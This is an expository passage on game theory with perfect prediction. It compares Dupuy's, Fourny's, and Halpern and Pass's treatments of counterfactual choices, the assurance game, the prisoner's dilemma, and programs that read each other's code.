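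This condition sometimes settles a game. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, the player who announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields exactly 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so we discard 1. With 1 gone, announcing 2 yields exactly 2, while anything higher yields at least 2.5, so we discard 2 as well. Continuing in this way leaves only 100.

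In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition rules out neither move. Cooperating yields 0 or 2 and defecting yields 1 or 3, so either can be rational, depending on what a player thinks would happen if they switched. Dupuy's stronger assumptions allow only cooperation. One difference is that he requires a deviating player to be rational in the world where they deviate, whereas Halpern and Pass require this only of the other players.

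### Why would the prediction have changed?

The main objection to Dupuy's approach is that it stipulates the link between choices and predictions without explaining it. *Contingent Free Choice* accepts that whether a counterfactual holds is "a matter of assumption" about how we organise possible worlds, so someone who prefers backward induction can make the other assumption.

Fourny's papers offer several replies. One reply compares the players to entangled particles. If one particle's result had been different, the other's would have been different too, although neither affects the other. But the particles were prepared together, and a well-tested theory connects their results. The description of the assurance game includes no such connection between Mary's choice and Peter's forecast.

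Baczyk and Fourny add that if a player had chosen differently, different events would have led up to that choice. As with Leong's raw counterfactuals, this lets the past vary without backward causation. But Mary's past could have been different without Peter's forecast being different, unless he was responding to something in that past.

Alternatively, the players may only need to believe in perfect prediction. If Peter and Mary both believe in it, they reach (1, 1) whether or not the belief is true. If only Peter believes in it, he passes, Mary chooses (−1, 2), and he loses. If the belief is false and Mary learns this after he has passed, it no longer gives her a reason to choose (1, 1).

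*Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* (2024) studies agents who perfectly predict the total that everyone else will pledge at each stage of a game. It describes this as game theory with "Newcomb-like players", but calls such prediction "hardly plausible in a practical context".

Halpern and Pass attribute the dependence to the fact that plans can leak and guilt can show on a person's face, but they deliberately leave out the details. A firm that learns of a leak may change its plan, the new plan may leak too, and so on without end. It is also unclear what a firm "intends" to do if it can revise its plan after every leak. Their function gives only the state where these reactions settle.

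Computer programs that read one another's code offer a more definite mechanism. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, whatever the programs can see of each other. For example, if both programs always defect, neither player gains by replacing theirs, because the other program would still defect.

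Transparency alone therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection. To rule it out, Dupuy and Fourny also assume that in the worlds where the players choose differently, they are still rational and still predict one another correctly. According to Fourny, programs that read one another's code know one another's strategies only in the actual world.

### Moves left undefined

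Fourny and colleagues avoid the backward induction paradox by defining no moves at points the game doesn't reach. They don't even assume the players would be rational there. If Peter got 3 for stopping in the assurance game, he would stop, and the theory would assign no choice to Mary. Backward induction would still assign her the choice (−1, 2).

This works as long as everyone reasons as the theory assumes and knows the others do too. Parfit's driver can't assume this, because some of the hitchhikers he meets would refuse to pay, and he has to predict those refusals even though they never happen.
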